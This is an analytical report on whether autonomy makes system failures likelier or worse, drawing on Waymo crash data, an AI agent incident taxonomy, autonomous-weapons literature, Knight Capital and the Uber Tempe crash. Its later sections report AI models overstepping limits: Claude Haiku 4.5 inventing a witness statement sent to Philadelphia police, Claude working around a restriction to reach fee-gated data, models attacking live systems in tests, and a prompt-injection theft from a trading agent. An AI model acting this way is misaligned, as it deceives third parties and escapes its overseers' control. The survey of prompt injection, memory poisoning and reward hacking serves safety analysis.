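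*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States. Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736. Of these, they kept the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

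Waymo's cars were driving themselves, with no human driver, in 64 of the remaining crashes. They covered about 50 million miles in that mode, so the rate was:

64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

The rate for human drivers in the same places was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than theirs in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Across all four cities, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

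The figure for human drivers is probably too low, because around half of all crashes are never reported to the police. This makes human drivers look safer than they are, so it doesn't explain Waymo's advantage. The researchers' judgement about which crashes a driver would have reported could bias the result in either direction.

Waymo publishes more recent figures, which cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026.

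| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reported an injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Somebody died or was seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

In September Waymo (2026) raised the total to 270 million miles and estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes.

The figures count every crash, whoever was at fault. The last row is the least certain, because it is based on about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but a few more crashes would change the percentage noticeably.

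Waymo lists several limits of its comparison. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where the company's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It corrects the injury rate for unreported crashes, but doesn't correct the other two rows. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

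The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Including them is right for judging whether robotaxis have made a city's streets safer, but it probably makes a robotaxi look too good to a passenger whose alternative is a sober professional driver in a new car.

A crash rate also leaves out much of the unintended behaviour in this report, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire truck or driving between cones without hitting anything. The comparison doesn't isolate autonomy either, because a human driver and a Waymo car differ in almost every way. Comparing the same car with and without a supervising driver would be more informative. The IIHS data include 25 Waymo crashes under supervision, but calculating a rate would also require the number of supervised miles, and federal rules don't require companies to report mileage.

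The total number of incidents can rise even when the rate falls. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. The cars must therefore have driven more than three times as far. The city probably had fewer crashes overall if those miles replaced trips by human drivers, but it had more if they were extra trips.

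There is good evidence that Waymo's Level 4 cars crash less often than human drivers do in the conditions where the cars operate. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage.

### Autonomy in 695 incidents with AI agents

AI agents have no standard equivalent of miles driven, so researchers have had to work from lists of incidents. The taxonomy by Wang and colleagues draws on two public collections of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

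They then excluded 255 records that involved no real agent, involved no actual failure, or described a failure that did not arise between the agent and the people around it, which left 695. To see what the search had missed, they checked a random sample of 280 records it had not selected and found 23 more that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of all relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

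Two researchers built the categories by describing what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouping similar descriptions, and revising the groups over more than 16 rounds. They ended with 12 *failure modes*, and an incident could have several. They also coded each incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each thing the agent contributed, or high autonomy if the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. Both researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy, with a score of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their scores for the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

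The table gives the number of incidents with each failure mode. The percentages, added here, are shares of all incidents at the given level of autonomy.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
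| Limited visibility | People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Insufficient control | People can't easily pause or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the person asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices a mistake before it has effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
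| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent doesn't work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Overextended authority | Old permissions carry over into new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on the agent too much | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

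The high-autonomy incidents did not require a separate failure mode, but the failures took a different form. In one low-autonomy boundary violation, a student asked an image tool to make her photo look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

The figures don't show that either level is more dangerous. Low-autonomy incidents outnumber high-autonomy ones by almost two to one, but the low-autonomy systems may have been used far more widely. The researchers say that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure occurs, and they draw no conclusions from differences in size. This caution is necessary because a failure that nobody ever notices can't be recorded in a database. That could explain why undetected failures make up a smaller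 share of incidents at high autonomy, where people might be expected to miss more.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that an agent with less autonomy will still fail, but in a different way. Their data don't support so strong a claim. They found every failure mode at both levels of autonomy, but each could still be ten times rarer at the lower level.

They give other reasons for caution:

- Public records may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in English.
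- The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer technology.
- With only two levels, an agent whose user approves its plan counts the same as one whose user sees only a summary afterwards.
- The corpus is mostly software and leaves out failures that occur entirely among agents.

They also concede that they found no new mode partly because they developed the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. This seems only a moderate problem, because a random sample of 200 incidents would include about 70 with high autonomy. The breadth of the categories may matter more. Almost anything an agent does without permission can count as a boundary violation, so a new kind of behaviour could go into that category without anyone noticing.

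### Does autonomy create new openings for attack?

Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that each increase in autonomy is a "qualitative shift" that brings new categories of vulnerability, so defences designed for a simpler system won't be enough. Their five levels differ from those of Feng and colleagues.

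| Level | What the agent can do | New problems, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a script, with no memory | Few |
| 2 | Remember a little and plan specific tasks, like Siri or Alexa | Prompt injection, exploitation of ambiguous wording |
| 3 | Plan, act and use outside tools in a loop | Misuse of tools, false information planted in its memory, instability in long tasks |
| 4 | Review its own past behaviour, change its strategy and work with other agents | Reward hacking, mistakes that reinforce themselves |
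| 5 | Pursue lasting goals in any field, in line with human values | Apparent cooperation that hides other goals |

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the survey classifies how an attack or malfunction works inside the agent, while the taxonomy classifies what goes wrong between the agent and people. Suppose an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory, and a week later the agent sends a confidential file to the address in the note. The survey would classify this as memory poisoning, which can only happen to a system with a memory, while the taxonomy would classify it as a boundary violation, as in the egg example.

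The survey's evidence comes largely from research on possible attacks, and it doesn't measure how often they succeed in practice. Its levels also combine autonomy with memory, tools and skill. An attacker can poison the memory of an agent that remembers past conversations, even if the agent asks permission for every action. The survey therefore supports the claim that more capable agents can be attacked in more ways, but it is weaker evidence that autonomy itself has this effect.

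Autonomy creates more opportunities for unintended behaviour in at least one way, by removing the person who might have noticed a problem. In one of the taxonomy's high-autonomy incidents, somebody sent a financial firm's agent a request phrased as routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records without needing anyone's approval. An employee reviewing the request might also have been fooled, but the attacker would have had to deceive both the employee and the agent.

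Attackers also benefit from repetition. If a hidden instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working each time, an attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, by the same formula used for long tasks. A person would become suspicious after that many strange requests, but an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones may not notice the repetition. And if thousands of customers use the same agent, an attack that works against one customer may work against the others.

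More autonomy probably makes other attacks harder. An attacker can't trick an operator into approving a payment if no operator approves payments. A drone that navigates by itself doesn't need a constant radio link, so an attacker has less opportunity to jam the link or take it over. Fewer people may also need passwords that an attacker could steal. Whether the total risk of attack rises or falls depends on which methods attackers were using, and the studies here don't measure that.

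### Likelihood by origin

The next table applies this evidence to the three origins. Crash statistics don't separate failures by origin, so they have their own row.

| Origin | Accidents, as autonomy rises | Openings for attack, as autonomy rises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | Unknown per action; rises per task if tasks get longer and faults don't get rarer | Widen if the system also gains memory, tools or planning | Arithmetic for accidents; the survey by Su and colleagues for attacks |
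| Operating environment | Unknown | Widen where an agent acts on content that nobody has read; narrow where a machine no longer needs a remote link | Single incidents and reasoning, with no rates |
| System use | Probably rises while a person still has to supervise; falls for driving errors once nobody has to drive | Widen if old permissions carry over; narrow if there are fewer operators to deceive | Experiments mostly on students, which Jamieson and Skraaning dispute for expert crews; single incidents for attacks |
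| All origins together | Falls for crashes when Waymo's cars replace human drivers; unknown for AI agents | Unknown | IIHS and Waymo for crashes; the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected can't give a rate |

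## Does more autonomy make the consequences worse?

More autonomy tends to make a failure worse when it means people take longer to stop the system. How much worse depends on what the system can do in the meantime and how many copies share the fault. Designers can choose both separately from the level of autonomy.

### Damage before a person regains control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016, Center for a New American Security) discusses weapons that would select and attack targets without a person's approval. It compares weapons by their *damage potential*, the damage a failing system could do before its operator can correct it. Damage potential rises with the danger of the task, the system's speed and range, the ammunition it carries, and the time the operator needs to respond.

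How soon a person can intervene depends on the type of control. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval from a person "in the loop". A supervised system carries on unless the person "on the loop" intervenes. With a fully autonomous system, the person is "out of the loop" and can't intervene until the task is over. A person who is nominally supervising a system may also lack real control over it. A steering wheel gives an attentive person real control over a slow self-driving car, but Scharre says it gives an inattentive person in dense highway traffic "merely the illusion of control".

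Scharre then imagines four weapons that attack enemy radars and use the same targeting software. In each, the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Wrong targets before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, who launches it at a known or likely radar | One |
| Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area | The weapon | One for each Harpy already in the air |
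| Drone that asks before each strike (hypothetical) | A person, from the drone's suggestions | One, if the person then notices the mistake |
| Drone that doesn't ask (hypothetical) | The drone | As many as its missiles can hit |

A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and a Harpy for more than two and a half hours, so a Harpy is more likely to find a wrong target. But each can destroy only one target, so comparing them mostly shows a difference in likelihood. The two drones are a better test of severity, because they could be the same aircraft, differing only in whether it needs a person's approval.

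Scharre gives no formula, but the argument extends the earlier one for harm that builds up until somebody stops it. It adds the number of copies:

harm = harmful actions per minute × minutes to detect and stop × harm per action × number of copies

Suppose a faulty system takes one harmful action a minute.

| Supervision | Harmful actions by one system | By 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | About 1 | About 100, if a different person supervises each copy |
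| A person watches constantly and needs 5 minutes to stop it | Up to 5 | Up to 500 |
| A person checks every hour and needs 5 minutes to stop it | Up to 65 | Up to 6,500 |

The last row is for a fault that appears just after a check. If the fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for a check is 30 minutes, and the average number of harmful actions is 35. The first row is for a person who approves one harmful action by mistake, sees the result and refuses the next. A less careful person would approve more. The clerk in the earlier invoice example, who missed 70% of wrong payments, would approve an average of 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 of them before catching one, still far fewer than 65.

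The formula overestimates the harm if the system runs out of a limited resource before the failure is stopped. A drone with four missiles can't make 65 wrong strikes, and an agent with a $500 spending limit can't lose $5,000 of its owner's money. Of the terms in the formula, autonomy directly changes only the time it takes to detect and stop a failure. The other terms may change too, because a system that doesn't wait for approval can act faster, and a company that doesn't need a supervisor for each copy can afford more copies.

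### Tight coupling and normal accidents

Operators may notice a failure quickly and still not know how to stop it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that such failures are unavoidable in some technologies. These technologies are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also *tightly coupled*, which Perrow defined as having "no slack or buffer or give" between parts, so one failure quickly causes another. Perrow called the resulting accidents *normal* because they are inevitable over a long enough period, even if rare.

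The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. In Scharre's account, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened automatically, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Its indicator light failed.

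All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and 2 hours 20 minutes to find the open one. They knew almost immediately that something was wrong, but the control room had about 2,000 alarms and some of the instruments were misleading. Nobody died, though the cleanup cost $1 billion. For a system like this, the time in the formula has to include the time people need to work out what is happening.

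John Borrie applied these ideas to human control of weapons in a 2014 talk for the UN institute UNIDIR. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) cites the talk and develops the argument. According to the report, at least some autonomous weapons are likely to be complex and tightly coupled, partly because many machine-learning systems rely on one large network whose reasoning even the operators can't follow. Commanders who want to surprise an enemy may also prefer radio silence to supervision. Scharre credits Borrie with the point that a weapon which ignores commands could disrupt an army's operations without firing at anything, like a "mad guard dog".

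*High reliability theory* is more optimistic and holds that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely with good design, constant training and attention to small failures. The US Navy's submarine safety record supports this view. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons.

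Normal accident theory is hard to test, because it predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often. It is more useful as a guide to design, because it implies that designers should leave some slack between one failure and the next. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker. Human approval did not stop a Patriot from shooting down a British Tornado in 2003, but people could then halt the system. A fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the mistake many times. The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. People did not prevent the loss of an F-18 about a week later, so the circuit breaker was only partly effective.

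### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a faulty update to its trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, explains how it happened.

Knight's order router split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on the old code. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

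When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the setting activated the old code, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

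The average loss was about $115 a trade, so the formula gives:

89,000 trades a minute × 45 minutes × $115 ≈ $460 million

This estimate leaves out the number of copies because the trading rate already covers all the servers. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the router after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million. This is a rough figure because Knight's final loss also depended on the prices at which it sold the shares.

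Knight had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. If the shares accumulated at a steady rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

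Knight's staff then made the problem worse while trying to find its cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the old code began running on those as well. This attempt to shorten the failure increased the number of faulty copies in the formula from one to eight.

The router followed fixed rules and had little autonomy, so the case is better evidence about speed and missing safeguards than about machines that make their own decisions. The SEC concluded that automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". It also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier mistakes. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others needed similar controls. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

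### One fault in every copy

Scharre argues that machines with identical software can all make the same mistake at once, while people's differences protect them against mass failure. One soldier can make a terrible mistake, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same one at once. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the problem, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft.

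An average failure rate can hide this danger. Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery robots, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, so that one fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly 1 in 9 million. But if the same rare condition makes every robot fail, the company could go 999 days without a failure and then lose all 1,000 robots at once. The average is the same in both cases, but a city could cope much more easily with one broken robot a day.

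The origin of a failure affects how many machines fail together. A software design fault is usually present in every machine that runs the same version. A trigger in the operating environment may affect only the machines in one place, as when a power cut stranded robotaxis in San Francisco. A mistake in system use often affects one machine, but it can be as widespread as a design fault if an owner applies the same bad setting to a whole fleet.

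Shared software also helps attackers, because a vulnerability in one machine is probably in the others. In 2015 two hackers revealed that they could remotely control the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars while people were driving them. Finding such a vulnerability may take months, but an attacker may be able to reuse it on another car with much less work. Reaching thousands of cars would still be difficult if the attacker had to connect to each one separately. It would be easier if all the cars accepted commands or updates from one service and the attacker took it over.

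An attack of this kind can also disable the means of stopping it. Scharre notes that today's supervised weapons are on ships, bases or vehicles where the crew can physically switch them off. A remote operator must rely on software, which the attacker may also control. Cutting the communications link would close one route for an attacker, but malicious software could still enter during maintenance, and the operator could no longer recall the machine. Scharre expects keeping the link to be less risky in most cases.

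Identical software also has an advantage, because one repair can reach every copy, as it did when Waymo updated its cars to recognise roadworks better. Designers can also avoid relying on one program. Kott and colleagues suggest redundant agents, for example three implementations that vote on the next action. This would help only if the three made different mistakes, which they might not if they were trained on the same data.

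### Autonomy without much reach

Scharre's examples are weapons, which are dangerous even when they work as intended. Many autonomous systems can't do much damage however long they run. A robot vacuum cleaner may work unsupervised all day, but even its worst failures rarely cause damage outside one home.

The same is true of some software. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, describes an agent that investigates faults with read-only access. Choosing its own diagnostic queries can make the agent more capable and, in this report's terms, more autonomous, but its reach stays the same because it still has no permission to change anything. It couldn't delete a customer's account, but it could mislead the engineers who read its findings or overload a service with queries. If it could also send messages, it could disclose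 private data.

This suggests that the severity of the harm can depend more on an agent's permissions than on supervision. Suppose one agent works unsupervised on a disposable copy of a database and makes 65 harmful changes before anybody checks. Another works on the live database and asks for approval before every action, but a tired engineer approves a command that deletes the database. The supervised agent does far more harm with that one command than the unsupervised agent does with its 65 changes.

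Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, nevertheless state as a design rule that "autonomy raises failure severity". Their survey covers agents that run computer networks and cloud services, which they place on four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summarise records |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic tools and suggest causes |
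| Planner–executor | Propose changes and carry out a limited set of approved ones |
| Closed-loop | Detect, repair and check faults continuously, within narrow limits |

At the lower levels of autonomy, the main damage is wasted time, unsupported advice and misleading explanations. At the higher levels, it is unsafe changes, slow recovery and actions that are hard to trace. Bilal and colleagues call the rule that severity rises with autonomy "qualitative rather than an empirical measurement". It follows from how they define the levels, since the planner–executor is the first level that can change a live system. Severity would probably rise at that point even if a person approved every change, so we can't tell from the rule whether the extra harm comes from less supervision or more access.

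They also say that strict checks that the agent can't bypass make harmful changes less likely. In their scheme, a closed-loop agent must have a narrow range of permitted actions and automatic rollback, which restores the previous settings when a change goes wrong. An agent could therefore work with almost no supervision and still do less harm than a less autonomous agent with broad access and weak checks.

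However, owners have reasons to widen an agent's permissions as they increase its autonomy. An agent that can work all night is more useful if it can also install the repair it has found. Limiting permissions is therefore a good answer to Scharre's argument only if owners keep the limits in place.

### Automatic safeguards

A person is often too slow to limit the damage. One control the SEC found missing at Knight was a comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it. An automatic comparison could have detected the excess orders almost immediately. Knight already automatically shut down some of its trading strategies when losses passed a limit, but it had no such shutdown for the router.

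Stock markets use similar safeguards. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes during a "flash crash". Researchers still dispute the cause, but automated trading at least made it worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015, they paused trading more than 1,000 times. As Scharre points out, no regulator can pause a war, so armed forces would have to build their own limits into their weapons.

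More autonomy can also make the consequences less severe when the system's job is to stop harm from elsewhere. Kott and colleagues describe agents that would defend military networks by reacting to hostile software much faster than people can, before it does major damage. If such an agent had to wait for approval, the attack would continue while it waited. For systems that control weapons, they suggest keeping the lethal parts physically separate so that even an out-of-control agent could not reach them.

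Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that careful automation in nuclear operations could give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. They also warn that automation is often brittle, meaning it copes badly with situations outside its rules.

Human judgment can catch a system's errors, as it did in 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report the attack to headquarters. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. An automatic safeguard would have helped only if somebody had included a rule about implausibly small attacks.

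Safeguards can also cause harm. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device. UNIDIR warns that backup systems add complexity and can encourage operators to take more risks. It gives the same warning about human backups, because they may have a very incomplete picture of what the machine is doing.

It therefore makes sense to use automatic limits where harm builds up quickly and human judgement where decisions depend on context. The US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and a person confirms each target. Human confirmation works only if the person has time to decide. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons with modes that fire without waiting for approval, because a large attack could overwhelm a human operator.

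### Measuring the effect on severity

ISO 26262 levels can't be used to test whether autonomy makes failures worse, because they already include controllability. Waymo's crash figures are a more direct measure, and imply that somebody died or was seriously injured in about 2% of the robotaxis' injury crashes, compared with about 6% for human drivers in the same areas. Here, more autonomy went with fewer and less severe crashes. But the robotaxi figure is based on very few serious crashes, and we can learn little from it about the dangers that concern Scharre, since most road crashes involve one faulty decision by one vehicle and are over in seconds.

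Among the AI agent incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, people noticed the problem too late in a much larger share of the high-autonomy cases than of the others. This fits the idea that autonomy delays intervention, but the counts don't show how much harm the delays caused.

Experiments could measure the delay more directly. Bilal and colleagues outline a test for evaluating one system, in which an agent makes 40 changes to a simulated network, half of them harmful. Testers record how many harmful changes the system reverses, how many good ones it reverses by mistake, and how long recovery takes, with a deadline of 60 seconds. If testers repeated this with the same agent and permissions, changing only how often a person had to approve an action, they could separate the effect of autonomy from that of reach.

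## How are real incidents classified, and do analysts agree?

Analysts can agree on all the facts of an incident and still classify it differently. This is especially likely when one company designs a system, operates it and sets its tasks. Uber did all three before a fatal crash in 2018, as did the AI company Anthropic before one of its models sent police a false murder tip in 2026.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

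On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's own data and a camera facing the operator.

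| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" (unknown object) | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
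| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause before braking because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision.

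Software design is clearly one origin of the weakness. The pause probably made the crash worse as well. The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds, and police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. From 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), it would have needed:

d = 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than 39 mph. The software could have braked this hard only without the pause and without its own limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, that warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

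The weakness also originated in system use. Uber put only one operator in each car, and the NTSB found that Uber supervised its operators poorly and did too little to prevent complacency. The operator in this case spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone.

The two triggers were the pedestrian's crossing, which belongs to the operating environment, and the operator's inattention, which belongs to system use. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's safety practices, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The software's misclassification appears among the findings but not in the statement of probable cause, so an analyst who copied only that statement would miss it.

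If an analyst needs a single label, the rule is to label the incident by the trigger's origin unless both the conditions and the use were within what the designers stated. The conditions were apparently within Uber's limits, which restricted tests to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed night driving. However, the operator did not follow Uber's procedures, which required watching the road with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, so the best single label is system use.

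A reasonable analyst could choose either of the other labels, operating environment or software design. The operator had looked away many times that evening without harm, so an analyst could treat the pedestrian's arrival as the only trigger and the operator as a safeguard that failed, and choose operating environment. An analyst could also choose software design because Uber built a system that needed constant human attention, even though NTSB describes prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

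Either the later software or a more attentive operator might have prevented the crash, so asking what would have prevented it doesn't settle how to classify it. Uber told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

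The level of autonomy is debatable too. Uber designed the system to drive itself fully on a mapped route, which suggests Level 4 on SAE International's scale. But a Level 4 system handles its own emergencies, and this one left them to the operator, so another analyst might record Level 2. The best entry is probably "Level 4 in development, with a supervising operator". Analysts are likely to agree only on the consequence, because MIL-STD-882E classifies a single death as catastrophic.

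### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test of its language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the form there.

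Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe the killer.

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The failure therefore went undetected for 72 days, and the police learned of it nine days later.

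The weakness has at least two origins. The model invented a witness statement and sent it to a real police force, which points to software design. The testers also let the model act on live websites with incomplete instructions, which counts as system use. They had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

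Analysts could disagree about whether a false murder tip counts as "destructive". If it does, the model broke a rule and the fault is mostly the model's. If the word covers only things like deleting data, the testers left a gap in their rules. That gap doesn't excuse the model's behaviour, since a sensible person would not need a rule against lying to the police, but it shows that the testers relied on the model's judgement.

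The open-ended task triggered the incident, so its origin is system use. An analyst could instead choose the operating environment, because the model would not have sent the tip if it had landed on a page on a different subject. But the page was ordinary and nobody had altered it. There is also no sign that anyone wanted the model to send a false tip, so the case isn't malicious.

The actual consequence was a false entry in police records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The worst plausible outcome was more serious, since detectives might have wasted time on the tip or suspected an innocent person. The model operated at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, because nobody approved its actions and people could only read the logs afterwards.

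The single label depends on whether Anthropic was acting as the developer or as a user. Software design seems a slightly better label, because the website was ordinary and the model stayed within the wording of its instructions, at least on the narrow reading of "destructive". But if a customer had sent the model to random live websites with the same instructions, many analysts would blame the customer. Anthropic's response addressed both origins. It is changing how it trains its models and has turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

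Anthropic's general explanation, "persistence", doesn't fit the Philadelphia case well, because nothing appears to have blocked the model there. The company attributes most of the behaviours in its report to persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That describes some of the other cases, such as one in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. An analyst who applied this explanation to every case would probably misclassify the tip.

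A similar problem arose with three earlier incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed these to misconfigured test infrastructure, incorrect information given to the models and insufficient monitoring. All three causes fall under system use. But one older model continued its attack after recognising that it had reached live systems, which suggests a weakness in the model too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier intended to address this kind of behaviour by blocking a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerting a person.

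### A theft through a trading agent's dashboard

Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents includes a theft from an AI trading agent's wallet. In March 2025, an attacker gained access to the agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make it transfer cryptocurrency worth about $106,200 (55.5 ETH). Nobody saw the queued instructions until the funds were gone.

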